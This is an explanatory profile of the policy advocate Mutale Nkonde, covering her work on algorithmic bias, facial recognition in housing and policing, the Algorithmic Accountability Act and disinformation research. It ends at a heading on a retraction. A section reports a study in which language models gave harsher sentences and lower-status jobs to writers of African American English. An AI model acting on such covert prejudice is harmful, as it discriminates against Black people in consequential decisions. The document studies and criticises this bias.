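# Mutale Nkonde on racial justice in AI policy and existential risk

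## Who Mutale Nkonde is and how she thinks racism enters technology

Mutale Nkonde is a journalist turned policy advocate who argues that artificial intelligence reproduces the racism of the society that builds it. She thinks the law should require companies to check their products for this harm before releasing them. She founded AI for the People, a US nonprofit that works to reduce algorithmic bias, and she says she has worked on bills in Congress and on technology policy at the United Nations.

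Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system gives systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others. A face scanner that fails more often on dark skin is biased, regardless of what its makers intended. Nkonde treats such bias as one of AI's present harms, meaning the damage done by systems already in use, such as discrimination, wrongful arrest and surveillance. Other people in AI policy worry most about existential risk (x-risk), the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People disagree about whether worry about extinction draws attention away from present harms, and Nkonde comes to that debate from years of work on race.

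### From journalism to AI policy

Nkonde was born in Zambia, grew up in Britain and began her career at the BBC, where she made documentaries about Black British culture, according to the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study. She moved to New York in the mid-2000s. According to a 2014 profile in the Amsterdam News, a Black newspaper in the city, she entered politics through Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. She then served as director of labor at Bill Lynch Associates, a political consultancy, where she worked on a public discussion of school suspensions and arrests. The profile, which does not mention algorithms, says that by 2014 she ran her own consultancy, whose first client made luxury travel bags.

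She dates the turn to 2015. She told the podcast Black Euphoria (2022) that a software engineer she knew had posted that Google's photo service tagged him and a friend as gorillas. When she called this racist, she said, people told her that it was a mistake and that she was crazy. She later held fellowships at Data & Society (a New York research institute), Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Stanford and Notre Dame. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Mutale Nkonde* page lists her as a visiting policy fellow from October 2023. She is also a doctoral student at Cambridge. The Harding Distinguished Postgraduate Scholars Programme's *Mutale Nkonde* page describes a study of how toxic online ideologies shape Black men's politics, while Trellis' speaker biography, *Mutale Nkonde*, gives her subject as the effect of language-model policy on Black lives. The descriptions may differ because her topic changed.

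Sources also disagree on when AI for the People was founded. Critical Race Digital Studies' *Mutale Nkonde* gives the date as March 2020. The Oxford Internet Institute says the organisation launched with the campaign for the Algorithmic Accountability Act, an April 2019 bill. The later date seems more likely for the organisation itself, because an author's note Nkonde published in May 2019 mentions her work on the bill but no nonprofit.

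Its methods have changed more than its aim. Nkonde at first called it a creative agency that would use journalism, television, film and music to challenge the idea that technology is neutral, and she wanted it to raise Black representation in public interest technology by 2030. One early project, described on Stanford CCSRE's *Mutale Nkonde* page, used hip-hop culture to teach Black audiences how AI governs the political information they see. By the time of the Nathan Cummings Foundation's *2021 Finalist* entry, it was focusing on government surveillance and online disinformation. According to Salzburg Global's *Mutale Nkonde* page, it advises decision-makers, and according to Critical Race Digital Studies, it took up shareholder activism in 2025. In June 2026 Nkonde discussed AI and human bias on Al Jazeera, an appearance reported in the Harding Distinguished Postgraduate Scholars Programme's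 *Mutale Nkonde appears on Al Jazeera's The Listening Post* (2026).

### Racial literacy

Nkonde's account of what goes wrong inside technology firms comes from *Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech* (Daniels, Nkonde and Mir, 2019), a short paper she wrote with the sociologist Jessie Daniels and the computer scientist Darakhshan Mir. They ask firms to build racial literacy, the ability to recognise how racism operates in technology and in the companies that make it, and to act on it.

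"Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech" divides racial literacy into understanding, emotional skill and action. Understanding covers six ideas: racism is a current problem; race intersects with class, gender and sexuality; people learn racial identities from social practice; discussing these issues requires a vocabulary; people need to interpret racial codes accurately; and whiteness carries symbolic value. Emotional skill develops in five stages. People start in denial ("I don't see a problem here"), move to avoidance, go through a confessional phase of telling everyone about it, learn to recognise structural racism, and finally commit to stopping the harm. Action means turning the understanding and emotional skill into plans that management supports.

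Their best example is Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor. A search for her name brought up an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record, though she had never been arrested. Sweeney analysed thousands of such advertisements and found that names associated with Black people produced the suggestion of an arrest 81–86% of the time on Reuters and 92–95% on Google. The paper reports that white-associated names did not show this pattern but gives no percentage for them, so readers cannot calculate the difference. The omission does not undermine the paper's main point, which is that the advertising system worked as its engineers had designed it, and they had designed it without thinking about race.

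The paper therefore rejects "colour-blind" engineering, the belief that code cannot discriminate because it is mathematics. Even if an engineer leaves race out of a program, names, neighbourhoods and police records will reintroduce it. Nkonde said in an interview excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2019) that people "want to pretend that it doesn't matter", and this pretence reinforces racist patterns.

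Daniels and colleagues also criticise unconscious-bias training, which usually relies on a computer test of how quickly people associate, for example, Black faces with bad words. They argue that after two decades it has not worked, and that the idea that brains are "hard-wired" for prejudice gives people no way to overcome it. The training also misses racism that doesn't depend on a prejudiced person, conscious or otherwise, as with Sweeney's advertisements. The publisher's announcement, Data & Society's *Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech* (2019), hints at this problem when it contrasts implicit bias with systemic racism. Diversity programmes let staff talk about "background" instead of race, and leave the few Black employees (2% of Facebook's workforce, on the paper's figures) to educate everyone else.

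The authors therefore asked firms to examine their products, culture and supply chains for racism, state their values openly, and adapt products to other cultures before expanding abroad. They also promised videos, workshops, a computer science curriculum and a tool for assessing racial literacy.

The paper makes a stronger case for its diagnosis than for its remedy. Its evidence that racial literacy works comes from medical schools. It reports no measured change at any technology company, and it doesn't show that teams that complete the five stages write software with smaller gaps between groups. The authors dismissed unconscious-bias training for lack of results, so they should have tested their own method the same way, but in 2019 they were still planning to develop the tool for doing so.

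### The tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers

In *Automated Anti-Blackness*, Nkonde (2020) applies the argument to Atlantic Plaza Towers, a pair of rent-regulated buildings with about 700 apartments in Brownsville, Brooklyn. In July 2018 the landlord, Robert Nelson, asked the state housing agency for permission to install a facial recognition entry system called StoneLock. *The landlord wants facial recognition in its rent-stabilized buildings. Why?*, carried by Pulse Uganda, reports the reasoning that the existing key fobs were easy to copy and could fall into the wrong hands. Tenants learned of the plan from the agency that autumn.

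On 1 May 2019 more than 130 tenants filed a formal opposition. Legal Services NYC's *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord's Application to Install Facial Recognition* (2019) sets out their grounds. The buildings already had a guard, round-the-clock cameras and the fobs. Rent law entitled tenants to renew their leases on the same terms, and requiring a face scan would add a new one. The system might also lock people out of their homes, in a complex where 90% of tenants were people of colour and 80% were women. The tenants' lawyer, Samar Katnani, told CityLab (2019) that the landlord would not let anyone opt out.

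They had reason not to trust him with more cameras. Management was already photographing tenants and fining them for offences such as failing to separate their recycling. Amnesty International's *Facial Recognition Threatens Your Human Rights* reports that when some tenants handed out flyers in the lobby, they received printed camera images of themselves, marked with their apartment numbers, and a warning that they could be fined for loitering.

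Nkonde visited in mid-November 2019 and found at least 75 Black people in a room debating the privacy implications of biometrics. That month Nelson made an unexpected appearance at a town hall and told tenants he was dropping the plan. According to Gothamist, he withdrew his application the next day and thanked residents for their "feedback". The Real Deal's *Brooklyn landlord nixes plans to use facial recognition software* (2019) reported the news on 22 November. Fabian Rogers, one of the organisers, called it a "great half step", which was a fair description because the withdrawal left no ruling that would bind other landlords. Nkonde credits bad publicity built on the tenants' own stories. She counts the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act, a bill against such systems in public housing, among the results.

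Nkonde calls what the tenants resisted "automated anti-Blackness," meaning racism that works through data-driven decisions that people assume are objective. Developers choose what goes into a system and how much each factor counts, so their assumptions go in too. Few of them are Black, and Nkonde's audit of AI research teams found one Black member at Google and none at Facebook. Companies struggle to obtain pictures of Black faces, the finished face scanners misread Black people more often, and intellectual property law keeps outsiders from inspecting the systems. She thinks "bias" is too weak a word for this because it leaves out the history. She places face scanners in the same history as a 1713 New York law that required enslaved people over 14 to carry a lantern at night so that white people could see them.

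Nkonde said on Black Euphoria that researchers train systems on the people around them, so a laboratory of three white men produces a machine that recognises white men. This part of her account needs correcting, because her article describes training sets of tens of thousands of images, which developers may collect from anywhere. At that scale the researchers' own faces hardly matter. It matters more which images they choose to collect and whether anyone checks whom the system fails to recognise. A team is less likely to check if the system recognises all its members.

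Most of her recommendations also don't apply to Atlantic Plaza Towers, the building she wrote about, because it is privately owned. She asks that government vendors carry out impact assessments (documented tests of how a system affects people, including whether it discriminates), that New York City's public housing authority set up a technology office, and that public housing observe a five-year moratorium on facial recognition. Only her final recommendation, privacy law covering all uses of biometric data in public life, might have applied to Nelson.

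### How often face recognition fails, and on whom

Nkonde bases the claim of unequal accuracy on two tests from 2018. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems and found them 99% accurate at identifying the gender of lighter-skinned men, but wrong on 35% of photographs of darker-skinned women. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of mugshots. The software falsely matched 28 members, and nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress.

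Those disparities are large, but they do not support a figure she gave CNN in 2021, when she said that systems from Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had proved "40% inaccurate when identifying Black people" (Berkman Klein Center, 2021). The 35% is an error rate for guessing gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a name. The 40% in the ACLU test is the share of false matches that involved people of colour. Of the 535 voting members of Congress, roughly 107 were people of colour. The test wrongly matched about 11 of them, or one in ten, and about one in 25 of the rest, so the error rate was about two and a half times as high for members of colour.

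Neither test provides much evidence about StoneLock. The Brooklyn Paper (2019) reported that StoneLock scanned a "heat map" of the face, which a company video claimed reveals neither identity nor gender to the naked eye. Its error rates might therefore be higher or lower than those measured on ordinary photographs. Both tests are also eight years old, so they cannot provide error rates for the products that police and landlords buy in 2026.

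Wrongful arrests are more recent evidence. Lancaster (2026) reports in *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* that the ACLU has identified at least 15 people whom police have arrested since 2019 after bad facial recognition matches. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) also counts over a dozen. Investigators in Jacksonville, Florida, were looking for a man who had sold a stolen car when their software flagged Jalil Richardson, one of the 15, as an 85% match. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in Charlotte and 53 more in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children because of the arrest, as Oladeji (2026) also reports in *North Carolina man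 says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest*.

Somebody could have checked in each of these cases. McConvey (2026) writes in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that Jacksonville police treated a list of candidates as probable cause, the legal threshold for an arrest. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, links a string of such arrests to weak investigation and faulty use of the software. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against a detective accused of relying on a face match alone. Police had arrested Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when the cheque was presented. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion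 by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

These cases establish beyond reasonable doubt that people are being harmed now. They do not measure racial harm, because the ACLU's count, as Lancaster reports it, omits both a breakdown by race and the total number of searches. The location of the cameras is better support for Nkonde. Amnesty International observed more cameras capable of face recognition in New York neighbourhoods with larger non-white populations, according to El-Bawab and Alfonseca (2022), in *More facial recognition technology reported in non-white areas of NYC*. If police search footage from those cameras, Black residents will face more false matches even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

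That makes better software an incomplete answer, as Nkonde has recognised. On Black Euphoria, she said that people who unlock their phones with their faces are training such systems to recognise Black people better, and she asked whether anyone should want that, given how the systems are used. In 2019 she told PBS that the priority should be "fixing racial bias in policing and in sentencing", a remark recorded in the Berkman Klein Center's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence*. The Jacksonville arrests support that view better than they support her claims about error rates.

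### Bessie Smith and the chatbot

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Nkonde applied the same reasoning to text. Her article for Ms. Magazine, *ChatGPT*, starts with the broadcaster Karen Hunter, who had asked the chatbot how the blues singer Bessie Smith influenced the gospel singer Mahalia Jackson. The chatbot gave a short biography of each woman and replied that there was no concrete evidence of a direct influence. But Hunter knew that Jackson used to listen to Smith's records as she cleaned floors.

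In Nkonde's explanation of the failure, a language model learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to predict a likely reply, so it can only repeat connections that people have written down often enough. Musicologists were the ones writing about Smith, and Nkonde argues that they played down her importance because admitting it would have meant admitting how far a Black woman had shaped American culture. She calls the cause misogynoir, the media scholar Moya Bailey's word for the particular contempt directed at Black women. When scholars leave something out, the training text lacks it, and millions of users read in the chatbot's replies that no evidence exists. Microsoft's plan to build the technology into its search engine raised the stakes. In *ChatGPT*, a column for Mashable that spring, Nkonde (2023) described the "knot in my stomach" that follows her excitement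 at each new AI product.

The mechanism is sound in general, but the article's only evidence that it operated here is one question put to one early version of one product. Nobody asked the same kind of question about two white male musicians or checked the training data. Nkonde's own details also slightly weaken her case. She lists Smith's places in the Grammy, Rock and Roll and National Women's halls of fame, honours that generate plenty of text, and the chatbot could identify both women. It failed to connect them, which could mean that the connection was rare in the training text, or that it was there and the model failed to produce it. Nkonde also concludes from this single miss that the chatbot was not aware of Smith's influence at all, which Hunter's question did not test.

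If the problem is missing text, the remedy is to add it. On the Media has covered one attempt by the company Latimer, which used the archive of the Amsterdam News, the paper that profiled Nkonde in 2014, to build a language model for distinct audiences. Its first intended users were historically Black colleges. Researchers have also started to examine assistants made with Black users in mind. *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants* (Egede, Al Haque and colleagues, 2025) compares one of them, ChatBlackGPT, with ChatGPT.

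### Prejudice that more text will not cure

A model can also be trained on a great deal of text about a group and learn negative associations with it. *Nature* published the clearest demonstration in August 2024, a study that Gupta describes in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*. The researchers took more than 2,000 tweets in African American English and rewrote each in Standard American English, keeping the meaning. They showed the models one version or the other and asked for adjectives describing the writer, without mentioning race. They scored the adjectives from −2 (least favourable) to +2 (most favourable).

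The words GPT-3.5 produced averaged about +1.3 when it was asked openly about Black people, but about −1.2 when it was asked about someone who wrote in Black dialect. In a similar exercise about Black people in 1933, human participants picked adjectives that averaged roughly −1.

The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. When shown tweets by a hypothetical murderer, the models sentenced him to death about 28% of the time if he wrote in African American English and about 23% if he wrote in standard English. They also tended to match dialect speakers with jobs such as cook and guard, and standard speakers with jobs such as professor and economist. No court sentences people this way, and five percentage points is a moderate gap. But the tweets differed only in dialect, a control that Hunter's question lacked, so the dialect caused the difference in sentencing.

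Companies had tried to train prejudice out of their models by having people review the answers and then rewarding the acceptable ones. This raised the scores on open questions about race from below zero to above one, but the dialect scores barely moved, probably because reviewers had little to object to in an answer that never mentioned race. The computational linguist Siva Reddy told Gupta, "You find all these problems and put patches to it," and argued for methods that change a model more deeply.

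The study tested GPT-4 and other models that are now several generations old, so its percentages don't describe the systems of late 2026. Its distinction between missing knowledge and bias applies whatever the version. More writing by and about Black women might teach a chatbot what Jackson learned from Smith, but it could leave a model's bias against a dialect unchanged, because the model already recognises the dialect well enough to penalise it. Correcting that bias calls for different training, and such models should be kept out of sentencing and hiring until they pass tests for it.

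Nkonde groups the two problems together as encoded racism, but the impact assessments she wants would handle them very differently. Testers could easily measure the dialect gap by giving the system matched pairs and counting the differences in its responses. They would miss the gap about Bessie Smith unless someone on the team already knew, as Hunter did, that Mahalia Jackson played Smith's records while she cleaned the floors.

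## The laws and rights she has argued for in Washington and at the United Nations

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require the impact assessments Nkonde wants. Democrats have introduced the bill in Congress four times since 2019, but it has never left committee. It would make large companies test the software they use for important decisions about people, try to fix any harm they find, and report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices.

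### How the Act would work

The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) applies these duties to companies that use automated decision systems, meaning software whose output serves as a basis for a decision, for a "critical decision". A critical decision is one that significantly affects a person's access to education, work, utilities, family planning, financial services, healthcare, housing or legal services, or their price and terms. The FTC could add to this list.

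The Act covers a company that makes such decisions if it takes in more than $50 million a year on average, has more than $250 million in equity, or uses identifying data on more than a million people, households or devices for its decision systems. Software vendors face lower thresholds ($5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity) if they expect one of those companies to use their product. LegisLetter's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2026) gives the same figures for the current House bill.

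The Act would not cover police or courts, because the FTC regulates businesses. That is a large omission given what brought Nkonde to the subject. In 2018 she approached her representative, Yvette Clarke, about software that sorts résumés, decides bail and recognises faces, according to the biography the U.S. House (2022) published when she testified there. The Act would cover the résumé software but not the bail software, and it would not have restrained the Jacksonville police who relied on a face match to arrest Jalil Richardson.

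Suppose a property company with $80 million in revenue wants to replace its letting managers' judgment with a tenant-screening score from a vendor with $10 million in revenue. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) covers both firms. The property company would start by describing how its managers choose tenants now and any harm this is known to have caused. It would consult outsiders such as tenants' advocates, and record any advice it rejected and why. It would also document where the score's data came from, check the privacy risks, and compare the score's performance in tests with its performance in use.

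The company would also compare results by race, sex, age, disability and several other characteristics. If it has no record of applicants' race, it may estimate race from proxies such as ZIP codes. Suppose the score rejects 30 of every 100 Black applicants who would have paid their rent, and 15 of every 100 white applicants who would have. The company would have to try to close that gap, perhaps by ignoring eviction cases that the tenant won. To leave the gap in place, it would have to write down a compelling, non-discriminatory reason and explain why nothing else would work. Measuring the gap is hard because a landlord only learns whether the people it accepted paid the rent, so it has to estimate how many good tenants it turned away.

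The company would send the FTC a summary report before using the score and another every year, including any racial gap it had measured. The public would see much less, because the Act's online database need only list the company's name, the kind of decision, the data sources and type of performance measure where possible, and a link to any appeals process. The company could keep the test results and the full assessment private. A rejected applicant could therefore learn that the company scores tenants and where to object, but not that the score turns away reliable Black applicants twice as often. The applicant also couldn't sue under the Act, since only the FTC and state officials could enforce it.

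The company also wouldn't need the FTC's approval. It would comply by testing the score, trying to close the gap and reporting honestly, even if the gap remained. But ordinary housing discrimination law would still apply.

The law professors Kaminski and Selbst (2019), in *The Legislation That Targets the Racist Impacts of Tech*, called the original bill "a good start" but doubted that it was strong enough to hold technology companies to account. The same doubt applies to the 2025 text, which requires companies to carry out the assessment only "to the extent possible" and lets them record a requirement as infeasible, for example because demographic data is too sensitive to collect. In the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section*, the sponsors defend this leeway on the grounds that nobody has yet settled what counts as a good enough assessment. That is a fair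 reason to be flexible about methods, but it hardly justifies letting a company skip the racial comparison, since the bill itself suggests using ZIP codes to work around missing data.

### Four versions and one persistent objection

The 2019 version was broader and less transparent. It covered "high-risk" systems, which according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) included those that raised privacy concerns or monitored a large public place. *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), from Ron Wyden's office, said companies would have to correct the problems they found, but the bill didn't require them to publish anything.

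Joshua New criticized that version in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He pointed out that a clothing retailer would have to carry out an assessment if it counted customers by gender to allocate floor space. He also objected that the bill exempted small firms, kept assessments private, and didn't account for constant software updates.

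The 2022 rewrite at least partly addressed several of these complaints. Yvette Clarke's office (2022) reported that the sponsors had consulted dozens of experts and advocacy groups. The sponsors replaced the "high-risk" category with the list of critical decisions, which exempts the clothing retailer. They also added the public database and 75 new FTC staff, and extended the bill to smaller vendors. But a landlord with $4 million in revenue who writes his own scoring program would still be exempt, even though a wrongful rejection hurts his applicants just as much. The later texts also require continuous assessment but don't specify which software updates require new tests.

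New's main objection applies to every version of the Act. He argued that a decision that can do serious harm should be treated the same whether a person or an algorithm makes it, and that regulating only the algorithm discourages companies from using software that might be fairer. The Act responds by having the assessment describe the process the algorithm replaces. If the letting managers had been rejecting 40 of every 100 reliable Black applicants, the assessment would show that the score, which rejects 30, was an improvement. But New is still right that the company could avoid the work by keeping its managers, whose decisions would not require an assessment.

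A better reason to treat software differently is its reach. A prejudiced manager affects only the buildings he manages, while a vendor's score affects every landlord who buys it. Software is also far easier to test. Researchers could show language models thousands of tweets in two dialects and count the differences, which nobody can do with a letting manager. I would not expect New's alternative to work as well. He wanted assessments to be voluntary, and companies that had done one would get 30 or 60 days to fix any problem. Companies confident of passing would volunteer, while those with most to hide could skip the assessment and hope the FTC never investigated them.

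The bill has changed little since 2022. Yvette Clarke's office (2023) presented the 2023 version as applying to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. But that version defines an automated decision system the same way the 2022 bill did, so the 2022 bill would already have covered a chatbot that ranked tenants. According to PolicySoup's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), the current House version uses the term "covered algorithms" instead of "automated decision system".

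House support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act has barely changed in six years. The 2019 House bill had 32 sponsors, and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists 31 for the current one, all of them Democrats in both cases. In late summer 2026 the House bill and its Senate companion were still in committee, where they had been since 2025. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Even if the next Congress passed the Act in its first year, companies would have no duties until about 2031, because the FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years later.

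### Nkonde's part in it

Nkonde's biographies credit her with more than independent records can confirm. Her speaker page for a 2025 UN forum calls her "chief advocate" for the Act, starting in 2017. The Oxford Internet Institute says her nonprofit led the advocacy for its introduction. Data & Society, where she was a fellow when the bill appeared, said only that she had advised Clarke on technology since 2016 and was part of the team that helped introduce it. The House biography says she worked with Clarke's team "on the drafting". It also says she approached Clarke about algorithms in 2018, which is hard to reconcile with her having been chief advocate a year earlier.

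The best contemporary evidence from outside these biographies is The Plug's 2019 article *Black Lawmakers are in the Fight to Regulate Tech (Part II)*, which reported that Nkonde worked with Clarke to introduce the House bill. The reporter had interviewed Nkonde, so the detail may have come from her. The sponsors' 2019 announcement doesn't name her, and the 2022 list of endorsers omits AI for the People. Neither omission proves much, since politicians seldom thank advisers in press releases. In September 2025, Yvette Clarke's office (2025) listed AI for the People as an endorser and quoted Nkonde in support. Together these records support calling her an outside adviser who worked with Clarke's office on the 2019 bill, but they don't establish that she wrote it, led the campaign for it or belonged to the congressional staff.

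She had modest hopes for the bill. She told The Plug that it "puts race in the conversation" but wasn't a plan to fix racism in technology.

According to the House biography, she also worked with Clarke's office on two other bills from 2019. The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act would have required makers of realistic fake video or audio to label it. The No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act would have banned face recognition and similar systems from federally supported housing. It would not have covered the private Brooklyn towers whose tenants she had visited. Neither bill left committee. Nkonde then turned to storytelling to build the political will that Congress lacked, and a television news segment on shareholders' campaigns against facial recognition won a New York Emmy in 2021.

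Nkonde returned to Congress on 1 March 2022, when a House subcommittee considered five technology bills, including the new version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on "Holding Big Tech Accountable"* (2022) lists her as one of four witnesses; the others came from Consumer Reports, the search company DuckDuckGo and a Florida police agency. She spoke in support of the Act, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Her UN speaker page mentions consultations with the Biden White House but does not give their subject.

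### Did the assessments enter the 2022 privacy bill?

According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the Act's language on building assessments into product design went into section 207(c) of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan bill. The bill's text from the U.S. Congress would require companies that hold large amounts of data to assess their riskier algorithms every year. It would also require companies that develop algorithms for consequential decisions to evaluate the design and training data before release.

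The wording is different, though, and the section doesn't credit the earlier bill. If anyone borrowed language, it may have been Clarke's office, since her 2025 bill uses the privacy bill's term "covered algorithm". Section 207 was also tougher in places. It banned companies from using personal data in racially discriminatory ways and required them to give the FTC each assessment in full.

Nkonde's influence on the privacy bill is plausible. Its sponsor, Frank Pallone, chaired the committee whose subcommittee had heard her in March. The same committee approved the bill in July, as TechTarget's *Privacy bill ADPPA to police data sharing, algorithmic bias* reported, so its members had seen the Algorithmic Accountability Act a few months earlier. But many groups were campaigning for such assessments, and the text does not show whose argument persuaded the committee. The bill never became law,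 and The Record reported that a later draft of its successor dropped the civil rights and assessment provisions.

### AI as a defective product

In *AI for the People Remarks on AI Liability*, presented at a Senate forum in November 2023, Nkonde discussed product liability, the law that lets people sue over defective goods. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A design defect affects every copy of a product, a manufacturing defect arises when the maker builds it wrongly, and a marketing defect is a bad instruction or a missing warning. Nkonde discussed all three, mostly in relation to privacy.

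Her strongest argument is about design. In 47 states, she said, the injured person has to prove that the defect exists. Someone injured by a ladder can bring it to court, but people whose data an AI system has exposed may not know when or how it happened. The rejected tenant, who never sees the score, faces the same difficulty. Nkonde therefore wanted companies to do impact assessments while still testing a product, so that regulators could find defects before anyone is hurt.

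Assessments would only partly ease the consumer's burden of proof. They produce evidence, but a tenant who sued would still have to prove her case, and under the Algorithmic Accountability Act the landlord would hold the full assessment. To shift the legal burden, Congress would have to tell courts to presume a defect when a company has failed to assess its product or refuses to hand over the results. That would complement Nkonde's proposal well, because only the company can run the tests.

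The other two comparisons are looser. She gave excess data collection as an example of a manufacturing defect, citing Fog Data Science, a company that buys phone location data and sells police a searchable database of people's movements. But Fog's product worked as intended, so any defect was in the design. Her remedy, a rule that companies collect only the data they need, doesn't depend on calling the problem a manufacturing defect. She presented the rule as a way to reduce the burden of proof on consumers. It could prevent some of the harm, but it wouldn't change who has to prove a case in court.

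Her example for marketing was ChatGPT, whose makers trained it on personal information and copyrighted work without permission. She argued that buyers might wrongly assume they had full rights to what they bought. She relied on a 2023 Supreme Court ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait of the musician Prince based on a photograph. That case concerned the licensing of one picture to a magazine, and Nkonde acknowledged that nobody had yet won a similar challenge against an AI product. The idea of a missing warning fits algorithmic bias better, for example when a vendor knows that its score misjudges Black applicants but sells it to landlords without telling them.

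Nkonde also asked Congress to pay for civil servants trained to interpret the assessments, and to set federal standards that high-stakes AI systems must meet before they are allowed into the US market. The Act would partly meet her request for staff. Of the 75 new FTC posts, 50 would be in a technology bureau that could hire specialists in civil rights and social science as well as engineers.

Requiring permission is a much bigger step, because it would turn the Act's duty to report into something like a licence. People worried about human extinction also favour it for the most powerful models. Nkonde asked for this while holding up the Act as an example, though the Act's sponsors had deliberately avoided licensing. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 Summary*, from Ron Wyden's office, contrasts the bill with "burdensome licensing regimes" and broad new categories of liability.

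Her version would protect the tenant better, because the regulator could keep a biased score off the market instead of learning about it from an annual report. But somebody would have to decide how much bias to allow and how to measure it. A regulator might allow a gap of two percentage points between Black and white applicants, or none, and might measure wrongful rejections, all rejections or something else. Nkonde doesn't propose a threshold in her statement. Without one, officials would have no standard to judge a product by, and a company could fairly complain that it didn't know what was required.

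### The United Nations

Her work at the UN is harder to assess because the available biographies list invitations and memberships, not proposals. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, AI for the People joined a UN-linked round table on AI in 2020, and in 2023 the organisers of the UN's Business and Technology Project invited it to contribute. The project, run by the UN human rights office, advises technology companies on applying the UN's principles on business and human rights. Under the principles, companies should look for the harm they may do to people, prevent it and account for it. This is close to an impact assessment, but no regulator enforces it.

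The 2025 forum was the fourth session of the Permanent Forum on People of African Descent, an advisory body that the General Assembly created in 2021. One of its tasks is to contribute to a UN declaration on the rights of people of African descent, and a right to freedom from algorithmic bias would belong in that declaration. Nkonde's speaker page lists her credentials but does not attribute any of the declaration's text to her.

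Such a right would fill some gaps in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, because it could apply to police forces and courts as well as companies, and to countries whose legislatures have never considered a bill like Clarke's. But a declaration does not bind governments, so a tenant in Brooklyn could not use it to make a landlord hand over a test result. The US has also been a party since 1994 to the international convention against racial discrimination, which already covers practices with a discriminatory effect, whatever their intent. A new right would therefore add less legal protection than its name suggests. In practice, it would give campaigners an agreed statement that biased software counts as discrimination, which they could quote to the lawmakers who have left Clarke's bill in committee.

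## Her disinformation research, its retraction and her work with platforms

While her bills remained in committee, Nkonde was also working on what Black Americans see online. Disinformation is false or misleading material that people spread deliberately, and campaigners call it racialised when it exploits race. Before the 2020 election, Good Morning America reported on the Disinfo Defense League, a network of more than 200 grassroots groups set up to counter it. The Thurgood Marshall Institute's *What it Is, Why it Exists, and How it Harms Multi-Racial Democracy* uses a similar term, "racial disinformation", for disinformation about racially marginalised groups. Nkonde's work concerns disinformation aimed at Black people, even if it isn't about them, such as a false polling date sent to Black voters.

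According to the Nathan Cummings Foundation, AI for the People planned to find such material by analysing social media and then reduce engagement with it. Its main method was "entertainment education", which puts the lesson in a song or story because people argue less with a message when they care about the character delivering it. Examples were Black Disinformation Resistors, the hip-hop project Nkonde developed at Stanford, and #VoteDownCOVID, a 2020 campaign in Philadelphia. The campaign's organisers recruited local activists and media makers with large followings and helped them produce messages against voter suppression. She calls this inoculation, meaning that people warned about a misleading message are more likely to resist it.

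### The study of ADOS

The Philadelphia campaign grew out of research on American Descendants of Slavery (ADOS). Yvette Carnell, a former Democratic staffer, and Antonio Moore, a lawyer, founded the movement in 2016. ADOS wants the US government to pay reparations to Black Americans descended from people enslaved in the country, but not to Black immigrants.

In *Disinformation creep* (2021), Nkonde, Rodriguez, Cortana and colleagues concluded that the ADOS network used breaking news to discourage Black voters from voting Democratic and had stayed largely silent about COVID-19. They defined disinformation creep as mixing real grievances with slight distortions of the news until people reach a position that harms their own interests.

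The ten authors searched Twitter for #ADOS and two rarer terms, and collected 534,000 tweets posted between November 2019 and September 2020. MoveOn, a progressive campaign group, gave them access to another 1.36 million from Twitter's "firehose", the full stream of public posts. They counted these tweets by day to see which news events coincided with a rise.

They described reading the tweets in three steps. Software grouped them by theme, researchers read through the themes, and more software checked whether the themes held across the whole collection. But the paper contained no results from the software. Its visible evidence was a chart of daily tweet counts and four tweets:

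- In March 2020 Carnell shared a story about protesters who linked immigration to the spread of disease. She used the phrase "borders matter", which the authors read as a play on "Black lives matter".
- In August an ADOS account explained how to vote while leaving the presidential race blank.
- That month Carnell attacked Kamala Harris's record as a prosecutor and objected that she was not a descendant of American slavery.
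- In September, five days after the actor Chadwick Boseman died, Moore promoted a critique of his film *Black Panther*.

ADOS openly discouraged votes for Joe Biden. Carnell told CNN that her movement had not asked anyone to stay home. It wanted supporters to vote for Democrats lower on the ballot and withhold their presidential vote until the party offered a funded reparations plan. That is political bargaining, and the authors needed evidence of deceit to call it disinformation. They also called the strategy a threat to Black turnout, although people who skip only the presidential race still count as having voted.

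### Why the journal retracted it

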